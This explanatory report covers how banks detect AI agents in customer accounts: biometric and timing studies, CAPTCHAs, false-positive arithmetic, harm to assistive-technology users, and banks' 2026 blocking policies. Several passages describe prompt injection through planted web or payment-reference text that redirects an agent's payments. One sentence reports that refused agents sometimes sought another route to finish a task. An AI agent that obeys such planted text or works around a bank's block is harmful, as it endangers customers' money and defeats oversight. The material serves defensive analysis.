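Behavioural biometrics means recognising a user by how they type, move the pointer, touch the screen and navigate. A person moves the pointer along a slightly curved path, and the browser records dozens of positions on the way. An agent often sends a command to click a particular button, so the browser records a click with no pointer movement before it.

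Wang and colleagues found that all seven agents moved the pointer straight to its target in one jump and also scrolled in jumps. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted text into forms, while Claude filled each field in one step unless the researchers told it to type. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys with average gaps of less than 10 milliseconds. The students typed much more slowly and far less regularly, and they often pressed one key before releasing the last. Using 50 features of this kind, the classifier achieved an F1 score above 0.999.

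A bank may already own software that separates people from bots, but that software may miss AI agents. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four common types of classifier on human sessions and simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used automation tool. Three of the classifiers mistook 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the agent sessions for human ones. The fourth caught them all, but it relied on incidental signs such as missing scroll events, which the researchers consider a fragile basis for detection.

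When the researchers added "agent" as a third category and retrained the classifiers, the classifiers caught every agent in all 30 training runs. Much of this improvement probably came from including agents in the training data. The paper attributes it to the third label, because neither of the original two fits an agent, but notes in a footnote that a two-label classifier would also catch agents if its training data included them as bots. The third label is still useful to a bank that wants to treat an invited agent differently from a criminal's bot.

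Two simple measurements were enough to detect the agents: how often the browser recorded pointer movement, and how much the length of a click varied. Both reflect how the automation tool creates clicks and have little to do with the AI model. The researchers had expected to detect agents by their pauses while the model worked out its next step, but they could drop every feature based on those pauses without missing an agent. The classifiers also detected all 1,274 sessions in which the researchers made the agent's pointer or timing more like a person's. Those sessions all used the same kind of tool, however, and the paper says that detecting agents that control a computer by other means would probably require other methods.

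The comparison with people in that study is weaker than the perfect scores imply. The human recordings came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, so they included no typing or scrolling, whereas Claude filled in forms, read pages and logged in to websites. A classifier might have learned to tell the tasks apart rather than to tell people from agents. Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this, removed the features most closely tied to the task and got the same result for agents. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how people behave when they pay a bill.

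Studies also differ in the agent behavior they report. Wang and colleagues observed no continuous pointer movement from any agent. Kang and colleagues, who tested different products and later models, found that the agents based on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moved the pointer between clicks and typed text character by character. A bank that flagged every session without pointer movement would have caught all the agents in the first study but missed several in the second. Kang and colleagues' classifier still separated these agents from people, but it was trained on examples of each.

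The classifier also performs worse on unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third. When it used only behaviour, its F1 score fell to 0.80 on the forum task, 0.74 on shopping and 0.63 on flight booking. In some of these errors, it may have mistaken one agent for another, which matters less to a bank that only wants to detect software. Still, a bank's pages differ from those in all three tasks, so the bank would need recordings from its own website.

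Adding the browser's fingerprint brought the scores back to at least 0.93. However, the local agents all ran on a handful of the researchers' machines and the students used their own, so the fingerprint could have separated the two groups by their computers. That would not work when a customer and an agent take turns on one laptop. The paper warns against concluding that people and agents never share a fingerprint.

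Each session in these experiments was also run entirely by a person or entirely by an agent. In a bank account the two may take turns within a session, and averaging a measurement over the whole session would mix their behaviour. The bank could judge shorter stretches, but would have less data in each. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour before its score levelled off, or about one minute if it also had the fingerprint, and someone checking a balance may leave sooner than that.

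Behaviour is particularly hard to study on the login page because it has few fields and many customers fill them in with a password manager, which can leave much the same trace as an agent.

### Speed and order of navigation

A server can record which pages a visitor requests, in what order and how quickly, without any script on the page. Kang and colleagues found that the agents made requests in recognisable rhythms. The agents based on Claude and Gemini both kept a regular pace, fast for Claude and slow for Gemini. The agent based on ChatGPT sent short bursts of requests with long pauses between them, and 7 of its 30 visits took about 700 seconds.

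These timing patterns distinguished agents from one another better than they identified people, who had the lowest F1 score on timing of any visitor type. A person may hurry, pause or read every word, so human timing overlaps with that of several agents. Timing was also less useful early on, with an F1 score of only about 0.30 across all visitors after the first few requests. Combining every kind of evidence raised the score above 0.60 after three requests, about as many as a bank might have at login.

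The order in which a visitor opens pages can also help identify an agent. Four of the six agents left out the last exercise on all 30 of their visits. The researchers suggest that these agents plan their whole route in advance and tend to drop the end of it. On a bank's website, going directly to one old payment would be weaker evidence of an agent, because a customer who knows where to look takes the same route.

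Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested in more detail whether one agent can be told from another in *Known By Their Actions*. They gave 14 AI models the same 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, and recorded only what each model did on the page and when. All the models used the same harness, the software that passes a model the contents of the screen and carries out its commands. A classifier using these records identified individual models with F1 scores of up to 96%, where guessing would give about 7%. The least recognisable model scored 45.4% on one set of shopping tasks.

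A classifier trained on one harness performed close to chance when tested on another. Training on examples from both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. To recognise agents this way, a bank would need samples of each model in each product, and new samples after major updates.

Agents that the bank has never seen are harder still, because they can look like familiar ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could mark it as unfamiliar. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, most models scored above 0.6 and the best result was 0.84. One model scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, even though the classifier had recognised it better than any other when it was in the training data.

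Criminals can use the same technique, which is the danger the researchers set out to demonstrate. A hostile website that recognises the model behind a visiting agent can plant text that has worked on that model before. An agent that banks can easily recognise may therefore also be easier to attack elsewhere.

### CAPTCHAs

Besides watching visitors, a website can test them, for example with a CAPTCHA. This is a puzzle that its designers expect people to solve easily and programs to fail, such as typing distorted letters or picking out the pictures that contain a bus.

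In May 2025, many of these puzzles still stopped AI agents. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested people and agents built from the leading models on 20 modern types. People solved 93.3%, and even the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved far fewer. Less than a year later, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro passed one common picture puzzle every time. They passed Bingo, a harder puzzle in which the solver swaps tiles to complete a row, 80% to 90% of the time.

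The same researchers then designed 27 new types of puzzle that depend on motion, depth, memory or precise dragging. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles in an average of 31 seconds. The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting, solved 5.9%, and testing it cost about $3,100.

That large gap comes partly from how the puzzles were selected. Liu and colleagues kept a type of puzzle only if people solved more than 90% of the trial examples and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved fewer than 30%. This is a sensible way to design a CAPTCHA, but it guarantees a gap between people and the models available at the time. Developers have since replaced all of the models in the test, and the 2025 puzzles became much less useful within a year. A bank would need to test the new puzzles on current models before relying on them.

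Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, found a difference that may last longer, in how models reach the answer to a CAPTCHA. They gave eight models ten types of CAPTCHA. When only the answer counted, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0%. For eight of the types, they also checked whether the clicks and drags were a plausible way to reach the answer. With that check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8% on those eight types. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best under the check, falling from 71.3% to 45.0%.

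These models often found the answer but did not carry out the steps convincingly, so a puzzle combined with a check on behaviour is a stronger test than a puzzle alone. A 45.0% pass rate would still let many agents through, especially if the website allowed several attempts. The rules for a plausible drag would also have to accept customers with a tremor or an unusual mouse.

An agent may also stop at a CAPTCHA it can solve because its developer trained it to be cautious. *TuringSpace* (2026), a test published in November with models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, told the models in advance that the user had authorised them to solve the puzzles. The researchers also had a reply ready for any Claude model that stopped to ask. Such caution is useful to a bank, but the developer can change it in the next version.

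The deeper weakness of CAPTCHAs is that an agent can stop, ask the customer to solve the puzzle, and then carry on. The bank learns that somebody was present at that moment, but not who operates the rest of the session. CAPTCHAs also take up the time of every customer who gets one, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can be especially hard on people with disabilities.

### Voice and questions at the call centre

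Banks have disclosed as little about detecting agents on the telephone as on their websites, although Mills's sources said some banks had tracked agents contacting call centres. A bank can look for signs of an agent in the call itself, the caller's voice and the caller's answers.

A call from a number the bank has on file suggests the customer's phone, while a call from an unfamiliar number on an internet calling service is consistent with an AI agent running in the cloud. Neither is conclusive, because callers can falsify the number displayed and many people use internet calling.

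Software can test the voice in two ways. The first is to compare it with an earlier recording of the customer. An agent with a stock synthetic voice should fail this test, but a customer with a bad cold may fail too, and a good copy of the customer's voice may pass. The second is to check for small irregularities that speech generators leave in the sound. This is harder over ordinary telephone lines, which remove part of the sound, and with newer generators, which tend to leave fewer irregularities. A synthetic voice may also come from a customer who cannot speak and uses a speech device.

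Scripted questions about a date of birth, an address or a recent payment help staff catch a caller who knows little about the customer. But an agent with access to the account can look up the payment, and the customer may have given it the other answers so that it could make the call. Staff can ask something unexpected instead, but conversational agents can handle such questions, and an elderly customer might find them harder. Staff can also ask whether the caller is an AI agent. An honest agent will say yes, and for that agent, asking is probably more reliable than any analysis of its voice.

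## Choosing when to flag a session

A detector usually gives each session a score for how closely it resembles an agent's. The bank chooses a threshold and flags every session that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more agents but also wrongly flags more human customers (false positives). To set the threshold sensibly, the bank needs some idea of how rare agents are.

### Why most flags can be wrong

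In this invented example, a bank has 10 million logins a day, and AI agents make 0.1% of them, or 10,000. Its detector catches 95% of the agent logins and wrongly flags 0.5% of the human ones. On a typical day it therefore flags 9,500 agent logins and 49,950 human logins, so only about 16% of its flags are right.

This detector classifies 99.5% of logins correctly, fewer than the 99.9% that a detector would get right by never flagging anything.

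The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it looks for is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines the problem for software that looks for intruders on a computer network. Its example is a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it caught only 70% of the intrusions, the share of correct alarms would fall from 66% to 58%. In this example, that share depends much more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate.

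The same is true of the bank. Catching every agent would raise the share of correct flags from 16% to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.01% would raise that share to about 90%, with 999 customers still wrongly flagged.

That cut assumes a better detector. If the bank only raised the threshold on its current one, it would also miss more agents. The detector might then catch 70% of agents, in which case 88% of flags would be right, but the bank would miss 3,000 agents a day instead of 500.

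When many flags are false, the staff who review them may also stop trusting them. Axelsson cites research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggesting that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false, and in the bank's first example five in six flags are false.

### Combining signals

The calculation is easier to redo using odds. Before the detector runs, the odds that a login is an agent's are 1 to 999. The detector flags 95% of agent logins and 0.5% of human ones, so a flag is 190 times as likely for an agent as for a person. Multiplying the starting odds by 190 gives 190 to 999, or about 1 to 5, which is the same 16% probability.

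Now suppose the bank checks a second signal, which half of all agents and 1% of people show, so an agent is 50 times as likely as a person to show it. If the two signals are independent, the odds that a session with both belongs to an agent rise to 9,500 to 999, and the bank can be about 90% sure that it does. The bank can be this confident about only 4,750 of the 10,000 agents, because half of the agents flagged by the first signal don't show the second.

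The two signals are independent if people who set off the first are no more likely than other people to set off the second, and the same is true of agents. If 10% of the customers wrongly flagged by the first signal also set off the second, agents would account for 49% of the sessions with both signals. If half of those customers did, the second signal would not help distinguish them from agents.

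Signals from one browser are seldom independent, because they often have a common cause. For example, the screen size and processor count that Wang and colleagues recorded both describe the computer, so counting them separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Behavioural signals can also share a cause. When a password manager fills in a field, the page records no key presses, typing rhythm or corrections, all for the same innocent reason.

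A network address and pointer movement come from different sources, so they are a better pair of signals than two from the same source. But an employee who banks through an office's remote desktop may have both a data-centre address and a jerky pointer.

### When agents become more common

The next table uses the same detector and 10 million logins as the invented example and changes only the share of logins made by agents.

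| Logins made by agents | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 95 | About 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 49,950 | 16% |
| 1% | 95,000 | 49,500 | 66% |
| 10% | 950,000 | 45,000 | 95% |

Schwab's public count of a few dozen blocked attempts a week is a minimum, but it suggests that some firms may be nearer the top row than the second. A detector is nearly useless in the top row, but the same detector would work well at 10%. However, the bank would then miss 50,000 agents a day, and many of the agents it caught would be ones that customers had invited.

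If 1 in 100 agent sessions in the original example included something the customer did not want, 95 of the day's 59,450 flags would be for such sessions.

### Different thresholds for different actions

The bank can use different thresholds in different situations. Let p be the probability that a session is an agent's, F the cost of wrongly stopping a person, and M the average cost of letting an agent through. Stopping the session is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M).

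The costs below are also invented. Wrongly stopping a person for a quick check costs $2. The $20 cost for a transfer assumes that agents send payments of $2,000, that customers do not want 1 in 100 of them, and that the bank cannot recover the money from those.

| Action | Average cost of missing an agent | Stop the session if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing a balance | $1 | 67% |
| Adding a payee | $5 | 29% |
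| Sending $2,000 | $20 | 9% |

A flag that is right 16% of the time would justify a check on the transfer but not on the other two actions. At 90%, it would justify a check on all three. This calculation leaves out the annoyance to a customer whose agent was following instructions. Including it would raise every threshold.

Adding a payee moves no money, but it deserves more caution than viewing a balance because a later payment to that payee may look routine. The bank also usually has more evidence when someone tries to send money than it had at login. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a related approach for computer networks, which is to wait for a set time before responding. Acting on every signal is costly there, and ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

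### What a false positive can cost

The $2 figure is based on a brief interruption. Two orders from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, show that interruptions can be much worse. In both cases a bank relied heavily on automated flags, though neither involved AI agents.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America concerned prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits. From September 2020, the bank screened cardholders' reports of unauthorised transfers using a filter with three indicators. If a report met any one of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and generally froze the account. The CFPB found that the filter had wrongly rejected reports from tens of thousands of people in California. Customers went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or the loss of a car. The bank settled without admitting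 or denying the findings.

A rule that acts on any one of several indicators produces the false positives of all of them. The bank had some warning of this from an internal presentation that September, which acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts and called such a review "unmanageable" given the volume.

In the Wells Fargo case, employees did review the flags. The CFPB (2022) found that from at least 2011 to October 2016, when the bank suspected a fraudulent deposit, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. More than a million customers lost access to their money, for at least two weeks on average. Some of the deposits may well have been fraudulent. The CFPB's order requires the bank to use a lesser restraint, such as a hold on the one deposit, when that is reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud.

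The order also set compensation at $150 per affected customer. If $150 replaces the $2 in the invented example, the bank should be at least 88% sure before it freezes an account over the $2,000 transfer.

### Customers whom a detector is likely to misjudge

A blind customer may move through a page with the Tab key while a screen reader program speaks each item aloud. The page then records jumps between items and no pointer path. Wang and colleagues found that the curve of the pointer's path was among the strongest signs of a person, so a detector built on it would have less evidence that this customer is human. People who dictate text or use a password manager may also leave few key presses. Kang and colleagues also recorded almost none from the agents AutoGen and Skyvern, although both submitted text.

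There is little direct evidence of how often detectors mistake people who use assistive software for bots. Wang and colleagues gave no separate error rate for these users. In *Unintended Privacy Risks of Using Assistive Technology on Web Applications*, Amjad, Jah and Gulzar imitated screen-reader users on news websites, and some sites classified the visitor as a bot and required a CAPTCHA. But the researchers produced the movements with Selenium, a common automation tool that websites can detect by signs other than movement, so a real screen-reader user might have passed.

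The clearest case at a bank is HSBC's Android app. HSBC told customers in Singapore that the app would refuse access if it detected accessibility permissions, which let one app read the screen or record typing in another. The bank was concerned about malware that steals login details. On some phones, customers also had to turn off the screen reader before opening the app. MileLion's *PSA* (2023), a blog post about the resulting crashes, pointed out that the rule also affected password managers and some authenticator apps, and that other banks did not use it. HSBC has given customers in India the same instructions.

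In Hong Kong, HSBC describes a narrower rule for apps that come from unofficial sources and hold certain permissions, such as full control of the device. This rule does not flag customers for using the phone's own screen reader, but a rule based on where apps come from can still flag harmless ones. Tech Newsday's *HSBC blocks customers using sideloaded Bitwarden from mobile banking app* (2026) reports that some UK customers lost access after installing Bitwarden, a widely used password manager, from an open-source catalogue.

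Privacy tools can also cause a session to be flagged. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) tested rules that look for contradictions in a browser's fingerprint. The rules flagged every request from Tor, a browser that hides its user's location, because the time zone did not match the network address. They flagged none from Safari, or from Chrome with either of two popular ad blockers. A customer using a VPN could produce the same mismatch.

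An overall error rate can hide all this. Suppose that 1% of the people in the invented example use assistive software and the detector wrongly flags 5% of their logins. If the bank's overall false positive rate were 0.5%, they would account for a tenth of all false positives. The detector would also tend to flag the same people repeatedly, since they use the same software every time they log in.

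### Testing without known answers

A bank seldom learns who or what operated a session, so it cannot directly count the detector's mistakes. It can, however, create sessions whose operator it knows. Wang and colleagues gave each visitor a private copy of their website at a random address, so they always knew whose behaviour they were recording. A bank could similarly run agents on test accounts and count how many the detector misses.

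The share of agent traffic a detector catches in a bank's test depends on which agents the bank chooses. *FP-Inconsistent* used traffic from 20 bot services. DataDome, a commercial detector, caught 55.44% of the requests overall, but 97.44% of those from one service and 2.88% of those from another.

Measuring false positives takes far more sessions. If a detector makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Wang and colleagues' best classifier made no mistakes, but they tested it on a fifth of their data, which would include only about 109 human sessions, so its false positive rate could still be almost 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a bank would need about 30,000 human sessions without an error, drawn from many customers, including those who use assistive software.

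Those sessions also need to be recent. Axelsson describes a US military test in which detectors did much worse on new attacks but raised no more false alarms than before. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the harmless traffic.

The bank can check its flags on real sessions by asking customers whether they used an agent. If it contacted a random 1,000 of the customers it had flagged in the first example, about 160 should say yes, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Some might deny it if the bank's rules forbid agents. Only about 1 in 20,000 unflagged sessions belongs to an agent, so asking those customers would be much less useful, and the bank needs planted agents to estimate how many it misses.

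Complaints are a poor measure of how well a bank's filter works. Bank of America's cardholders spent hours a day on the phone trying to regain access to frozen accounts. Until March 2021, the bank generally sent those in California to the state's employment agency to prove their identity again. It made an exception only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Counting only the complaints that reached executives would have made the filter look much better than it was.

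Even the number of agents is hard to estimate from flags. The bank in the example flags 0.5945% of logins. If it knows its false positive rate is exactly 0.5%, it can calculate that agents make 0.1% of logins. But if the true rate is 0.55%, agents make only about 0.05%.

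## Blocking, extra checks and read-only access

A bank can respond to a suspicious session without knowing exactly who or what is operating it. It can limit what the session can do or ask the customer directly, and some of these measures work equally well on people and software. The table lists seven responses from mildest to harshest. Its last column gives the facts the bank doesn't need to know for each response.

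| Response | What it stops | Cost to the customer | What the bank need not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and watch | Nothing at the time | Some loss of privacy | Anything, until there is a complaint |
| Step-up check | Anyone who cannot supply the extra proof | A short delay before risky actions | Whether a person or software is at work, and whose software it is |
| Human approval of each payment | Payments that the customer sees are wrong | Having to be available for every payment | Who or what prepared the payment, and whether the customer let it in |
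| Lower limits | Large losses | Large payments take longer | Anything, if the limit covers everyone |
| Read-only access | Payments and changes to settings | Making payments without the agent | Whether the customer wants a particular payment |
| Refused login | Agents that the bank recognises | Losing the agent, or being locked out by mistake | Whether the customer let the agent in, and what the customer wants |
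| Forced password change | Logins with the old password | No access until the reset is complete | Whose software it is, and what the customer wants |

### How the milder responses work

When agents are rare, most flags are wrong. Logging then disrupts customers least, because a person who is wrongly flagged never notices. The record also helps later, when a customer disputes a payment or the bank wants examples for training its detector. But logging would not stop a $2,000 payment meant for a roofer from going to a thief.

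In a step-up check, the bank requires extra proof of identity or consent before a risky action, such as adding a payee. Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, said at a conference American Banker covered in June that checking identity only at login was holding banks back. When a bank checks at the moment of payment, more is at stake and it has more evidence to judge by.

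How well an extra check works depends on where the bank sends it. An agent that can open the customer's inbox can collect an emailed code. A request in the bank's app, which the customer unlocks with a fingerprint, is much harder for a remote agent to answer and would also stop a criminal's program that had only the password. Customers without a smartphone need another method, which may be easier to get around.

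Human approval goes further, because the bank shows the customer the amount and payee of every payment and waits for a yes. If the agent has misread "deal with the roofer's invoice" as an order to pay, the customer can refuse. But if planted text has redirected the money, the customer has to notice that the account number is wrong, which is hard when they already expected to pay a roofer $2,000. The approval request must also reach the customer by a route the agent doesn't control, because an agent operating the browser could otherwise click "approve" itself.

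Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports that the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. The assistants can analyse a portfolio and prepare trades, but users have to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. Users can still lose money if they approve a bad trade.

Approval becomes more of a burden the more often it is required. Deloitte argues, in a discussion of AI agents in banking, that putting a human at every step could defeat the purpose of having an agent. Approving one payment for a roof repair is easy, but a customer who gets thirty requests a month may start tapping "yes" without reading them, and the bank's record of consent would then mean very little. The bank could ask only about new payees and unusual sums, but it would then be relying on its own judgement of what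 is unusual.

Lower limits restrict losses even when nobody is paying attention. With a limit of $500 a day for new payees, an agent misled by planted text could lose no more than $500 on the first day, and the customer would have a chance to notice before it lost more. The limit would also delay full payment to the honest roofer by three days. If the bank applied the limit only to agents, customers making their own payments would avoid the delay, but the bank would first have to recognise the agents.

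### Read-only access, refused logins and new passwords

With a read-only access token, the bank knows which company is connecting and that the customer agreed. The token can't be used to make payments, so the bank never has to work out whether the customer wanted one.

The company holding the token may still leak the data, or the agent may look at more of it than the task requires. Anyone who sends the customer one cent may also be able to plant instructions for the agent in the payment reference. A read-only agent that obeyed them couldn't move money at that bank, but it might have other powers, such as access to the customer's email.

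People can have limited access too. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), effective 21 May, lets customers appoint delegates to use an account, each with a separate username and password. Some delegates can only view balances and transactions, while others can also make specified transactions. The bank can end a delegate's access without notice if it believes the account's security may be at risk. If the daughter who pays the roofer were a delegate, the bank would know who she is and the customer could keep their own password private. The agreement defines delegates as persons, so it does not provide a ready-made login for an AI agent.

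Issuing tokens does not prevent an agent from also logging in with the customer's password. A bank that wants to limit agents to read-only access must therefore block them at the login page, which works only if it can tell software from people. It may miss an agent running in the customer's own browser, or wrongly block a blind customer who uses a screen reader.

A forced password change avoids some of that difficulty because it disables the old password for everyone. The bank must also end open sessions and forget remembered devices, or an agent that is already logged in can carry on. Connections that use tokens can keep working because they don't depend on the password, but older budgeting apps that log in as the customer will stop working.

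A customer can defeat a password reset by giving the new password to the same agent, and an agent with access to the customer's inbox might complete the reset without help. A reset is the harshest of the seven responses because it interrupts the customer's own access. Being locked out on the day the rent is due may harm a customer more than the agent would have. Schwab had used resets against outside vendors in November 2025, so brokerages had some experience with them before Muse existed.

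### What each bank has announced

Large US firms mostly chose refused logins, and at least two of them combined these with data sharing by other routes.

| Firm | Date in 2026 | Position | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | 13 October | Refuses outside agents that use customers' credentials; allows data sharing through open banking providers | Chief executive on results call; spokesperson |
| Bank of America | 14 October | Limits agents' access to consumer deposits until liability is clearer | CNBC interview |
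| Schwab | 15 October | Blocks outside agents at login | Chief executive on earnings call |
| Citi | Reported 19 October | Refuses logins and transactions by third-party agents; allows limited read-only access | Bank's stated policy |
| Morgan Stanley | Reported 22 October | Blocks third-party agents | Unnamed sources |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Reserves the right to restrict or block certain AI tools | Bank's own summary of its terms |

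Dimon told analysts that JPMorgan would not allow "just any outside agent" to come in, which leaves room for agents that the bank has approved. The bank's spokesperson told Hong that JPMorgan blocks access when it detects a third-party agent using customers' credentials, but supports customer-authorised data sharing through open banking providers. Dimon also said the bank was building tools to protect customers, and according to Albu, outside agents must stay out until the tools are ready. Dimon warned on the same call that rogue agents could number in the thousands, but JPMorgan has not published a count like Schwab's.

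Bank of America gave liability as its main reason for limiting access. According to Albu's summary of the CNBC interview, the bank would limit access while it developed protocols for deciding who is ultimately liable when an AI agent authorises a payment. It also believed that a human should approve money leaving an account. "Limiting" could mean refusing logins, blocking transfers or both, so this policy is less definite than Citi's, which bars agents from logging in at all.

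The evidence on Morgan Stanley comes from unnamed sources, but two news organisations reported the same thing. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), published the day after the Axios article, cites a person familiar with the matter who said Morgan Stanley had blocked agents without seeing any "unauthorized or rogue" ones. The bank's spokesperson had denied only that there were "rogue" agents. The source's broader wording makes it more likely that Morgan Stanley acted as a precaution.

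### Whether Wells Fargo blocked agents

Published reports differ on how Wells Fargo has treated outside agents. On 26 October Beliūnas listed it among six firms that had restricted them since mid-October. Two days later Daly wrote that Wells Fargo and four other banks had either restricted agents or blocked them completely.

Daly's article links to the Axios report for this claim, but the report does not support it. Mills named Wells Fargo among the banks "racing to contain agent risks". A separate passage, which did not mention Wells Fargo, said that Morgan Stanley was blocking agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that later writers merged the two lists.

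In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), Wells Fargo reserves the right to restrict or block "certain third-party AI tools". When a customer uses an AI tool, the bank will share the information the tool needs and may treat requests made through it as if they came from the customer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the new section, under which customers use an AI agent at their own risk. These terms suggest that Wells Fargo does not block all agents, because a bank that did would have little reason to explain how it will handle their requests.

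Wells Fargo announced a right to block agents, and its terms allow customers to use them in the meantime. These articles don't show that the bank had imposed a general block by late October. It may still have blocked particular agents without saying so. The May agreement already let it end a customer's online access at any time, so it didn't have to wait for the November wording.

### Agents that still got in

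There is little public evidence that agents entered accounts after the blocks began. On 22 October, nine days after Dimon's announcement, Mills wrote in the present tense that banks were detecting agents inside accounts. But Mills does not date the sessions, and some or all of them may have happened before the blocks.

Dunya News reports that, according to a person in the banking industry, customers had in some cases shared their login with agents, and banks typically flagged and blocked "those transactions". An agent making a transaction has usually passed the login page already, so at least some banks seem to have blocked agents that their login checks had failed to stop. This source gave no dates either, and named no bank.

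In a keynote speech on 28 October, Schwab's Wurster described dozens of login attempts a week by one AI agent, but Schwab had stopped those at the login page. Some agents have probably got into customer accounts despite banks' efforts to block them, though no bank has published a case. JPMorgan's promise applies when the bank detects an agent, and an agent on a customer's own laptop can be hard to detect. A refused agent may also try another way to complete its task, as OpenAI's models sometimes did in tests.

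### Planning for the day after

The "day after" plans that Mills's sources described aim both to secure accounts and to restore customers' access. These aims conflict because a bank secures an account by shutting out everyone who might be the attacker, which can include the customer. The bank then has to let the customer back in without also letting in the attacker.

Mills gives no details of the plans, but the way agents log in, described earlier, suggests what they need to contain. If a popular agent received a faulty update overnight and started paying the wrong bills, thousands of a bank's customers could be affected by morning. The bank would have to end the agent's sessions, cancel its tokens and hold payments that had not yet left. It would also have to keep the logs and ask the receiving banks to return money already sent. Wires and instant payments are difficult to recover because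 they are generally final.

Customers would then need new credentials, sent by a route the agent couldn't read. A reset link sent to an inbox the agent manages would let it back into the account. Branches and call centres could check identities instead, but they can handle only a limited number of people a day. The bank would have to choose whom to help first, and a customer with no money for food has a stronger claim than one whose savings account is frozen. Wells Fargo's earlier account freezes show the risk of locking accounts without a good way to unlock them.

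Better recognition of agents would make such a plan less disruptive. If the bank could tell which sessions belonged to the faulty agent, it could suspend only those. Otherwise, it might have to force a password change on every customer who had shown any sign of using an agent. One of Mills's sources doubted that money alone would solve the wider problem, since AI is developing quickly and keeps revealing new weaknesses.

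### Security, liability and deposits

Banks defend the restrictions mainly by citing security and liability. Their case is reasonable, because a logged-in agent can do a lot and the bank knows little about its instructions. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the login-standards organisation FIDO Alliance, told Daly that banks were right to limit or eliminate agents' access while agents lacked verifiable credentials. The alliance works on such credentials and would benefit from demand for them, but his reasoning doesn't depend on that.

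Some of the incidents cited in support of the banks are less relevant. Hong mentions a Cloud Security Alliance note about a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. Criminals used those agents to break in from outside, so refusing agents that customers have invited would not have stopped the attacks. The campaign is a reason for banks to improve their defences generally.

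Critics suspect that banks have a commercial motive for restricting agents. Many customers leave money in checking accounts that pay little or nothing, and banks use this cheap money to fund loans. An agent could watch the balance, keep enough for the bills and move the rest to an account with a better rate. Customers can already do this themselves, but most find it tedious, and an agent would save them the work.

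A single customer would gain a modest amount by moving money to a higher-paying account. Albu reports that the average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while the accounts agents might move money to pay between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $5,000 who needs only $1,000 at hand could move $4,000 and earn between $128 and $196 more a year. Few people would spend an afternoon on that, but many would agree to it if they only had to ask an agent.

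Large numbers of savers have moved their money before. According to Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Merrill Lynch's Cash Management Account drew more than $200 billion in low-cost deposits from banks within five years by paying market rates while federal rules capped what banks could pay. Banks recovered after a 1982 law let them offer competing accounts. In China, users had put $268 billion of idle cash into the money-market fund Yu'e Bao by 2017, four years after its launch, according to McKinsey's *The end of inertia*.

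These precedents only partly support the critics. In both cases a company made moving money easy and the difference in rates was obvious, roughly as an agent would. But McKinsey also notes that savers moved cash on their own when interest rates rose in 2022, and in 2026 three large US banks still held $1.6 trillion in deposits that earned no interest. Some of the remaining money may belong to people who have not got round to moving it, but owners need some of it for wages, rent and bills, and an agent would leave that part where it is.

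### Checking the Apollo estimate

The $1.6 trillion figure comes from Albu's summary of a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. It is the total of non-interest-bearing deposits at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, and equals 16% of their liabilities. Paying 3% interest on these deposits would, by the report's estimate, cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

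Three per cent of $1.6 trillion is $48 billion, and an unrounded total of about $1.57 trillion would give the published $47 billion. JPMorgan, the largest US bank, made a profit of $15.3 billion in the third quarter (Sweet, 2026, *Big banks post strong Q3 profits*). At that pace, it would take about nine months to earn $47 billion.

The estimate is best read as the cost if every such dollar started earning 3%, not as a forecast of what agents will do. The report warns about household cash, but banks' non-interest-bearing deposits also include businesses' working balances, which a consumer's agent can't access. Households would also keep some money in checking accounts. If agents affected a quarter of the total, the cost at 3% would be about $12 billion.

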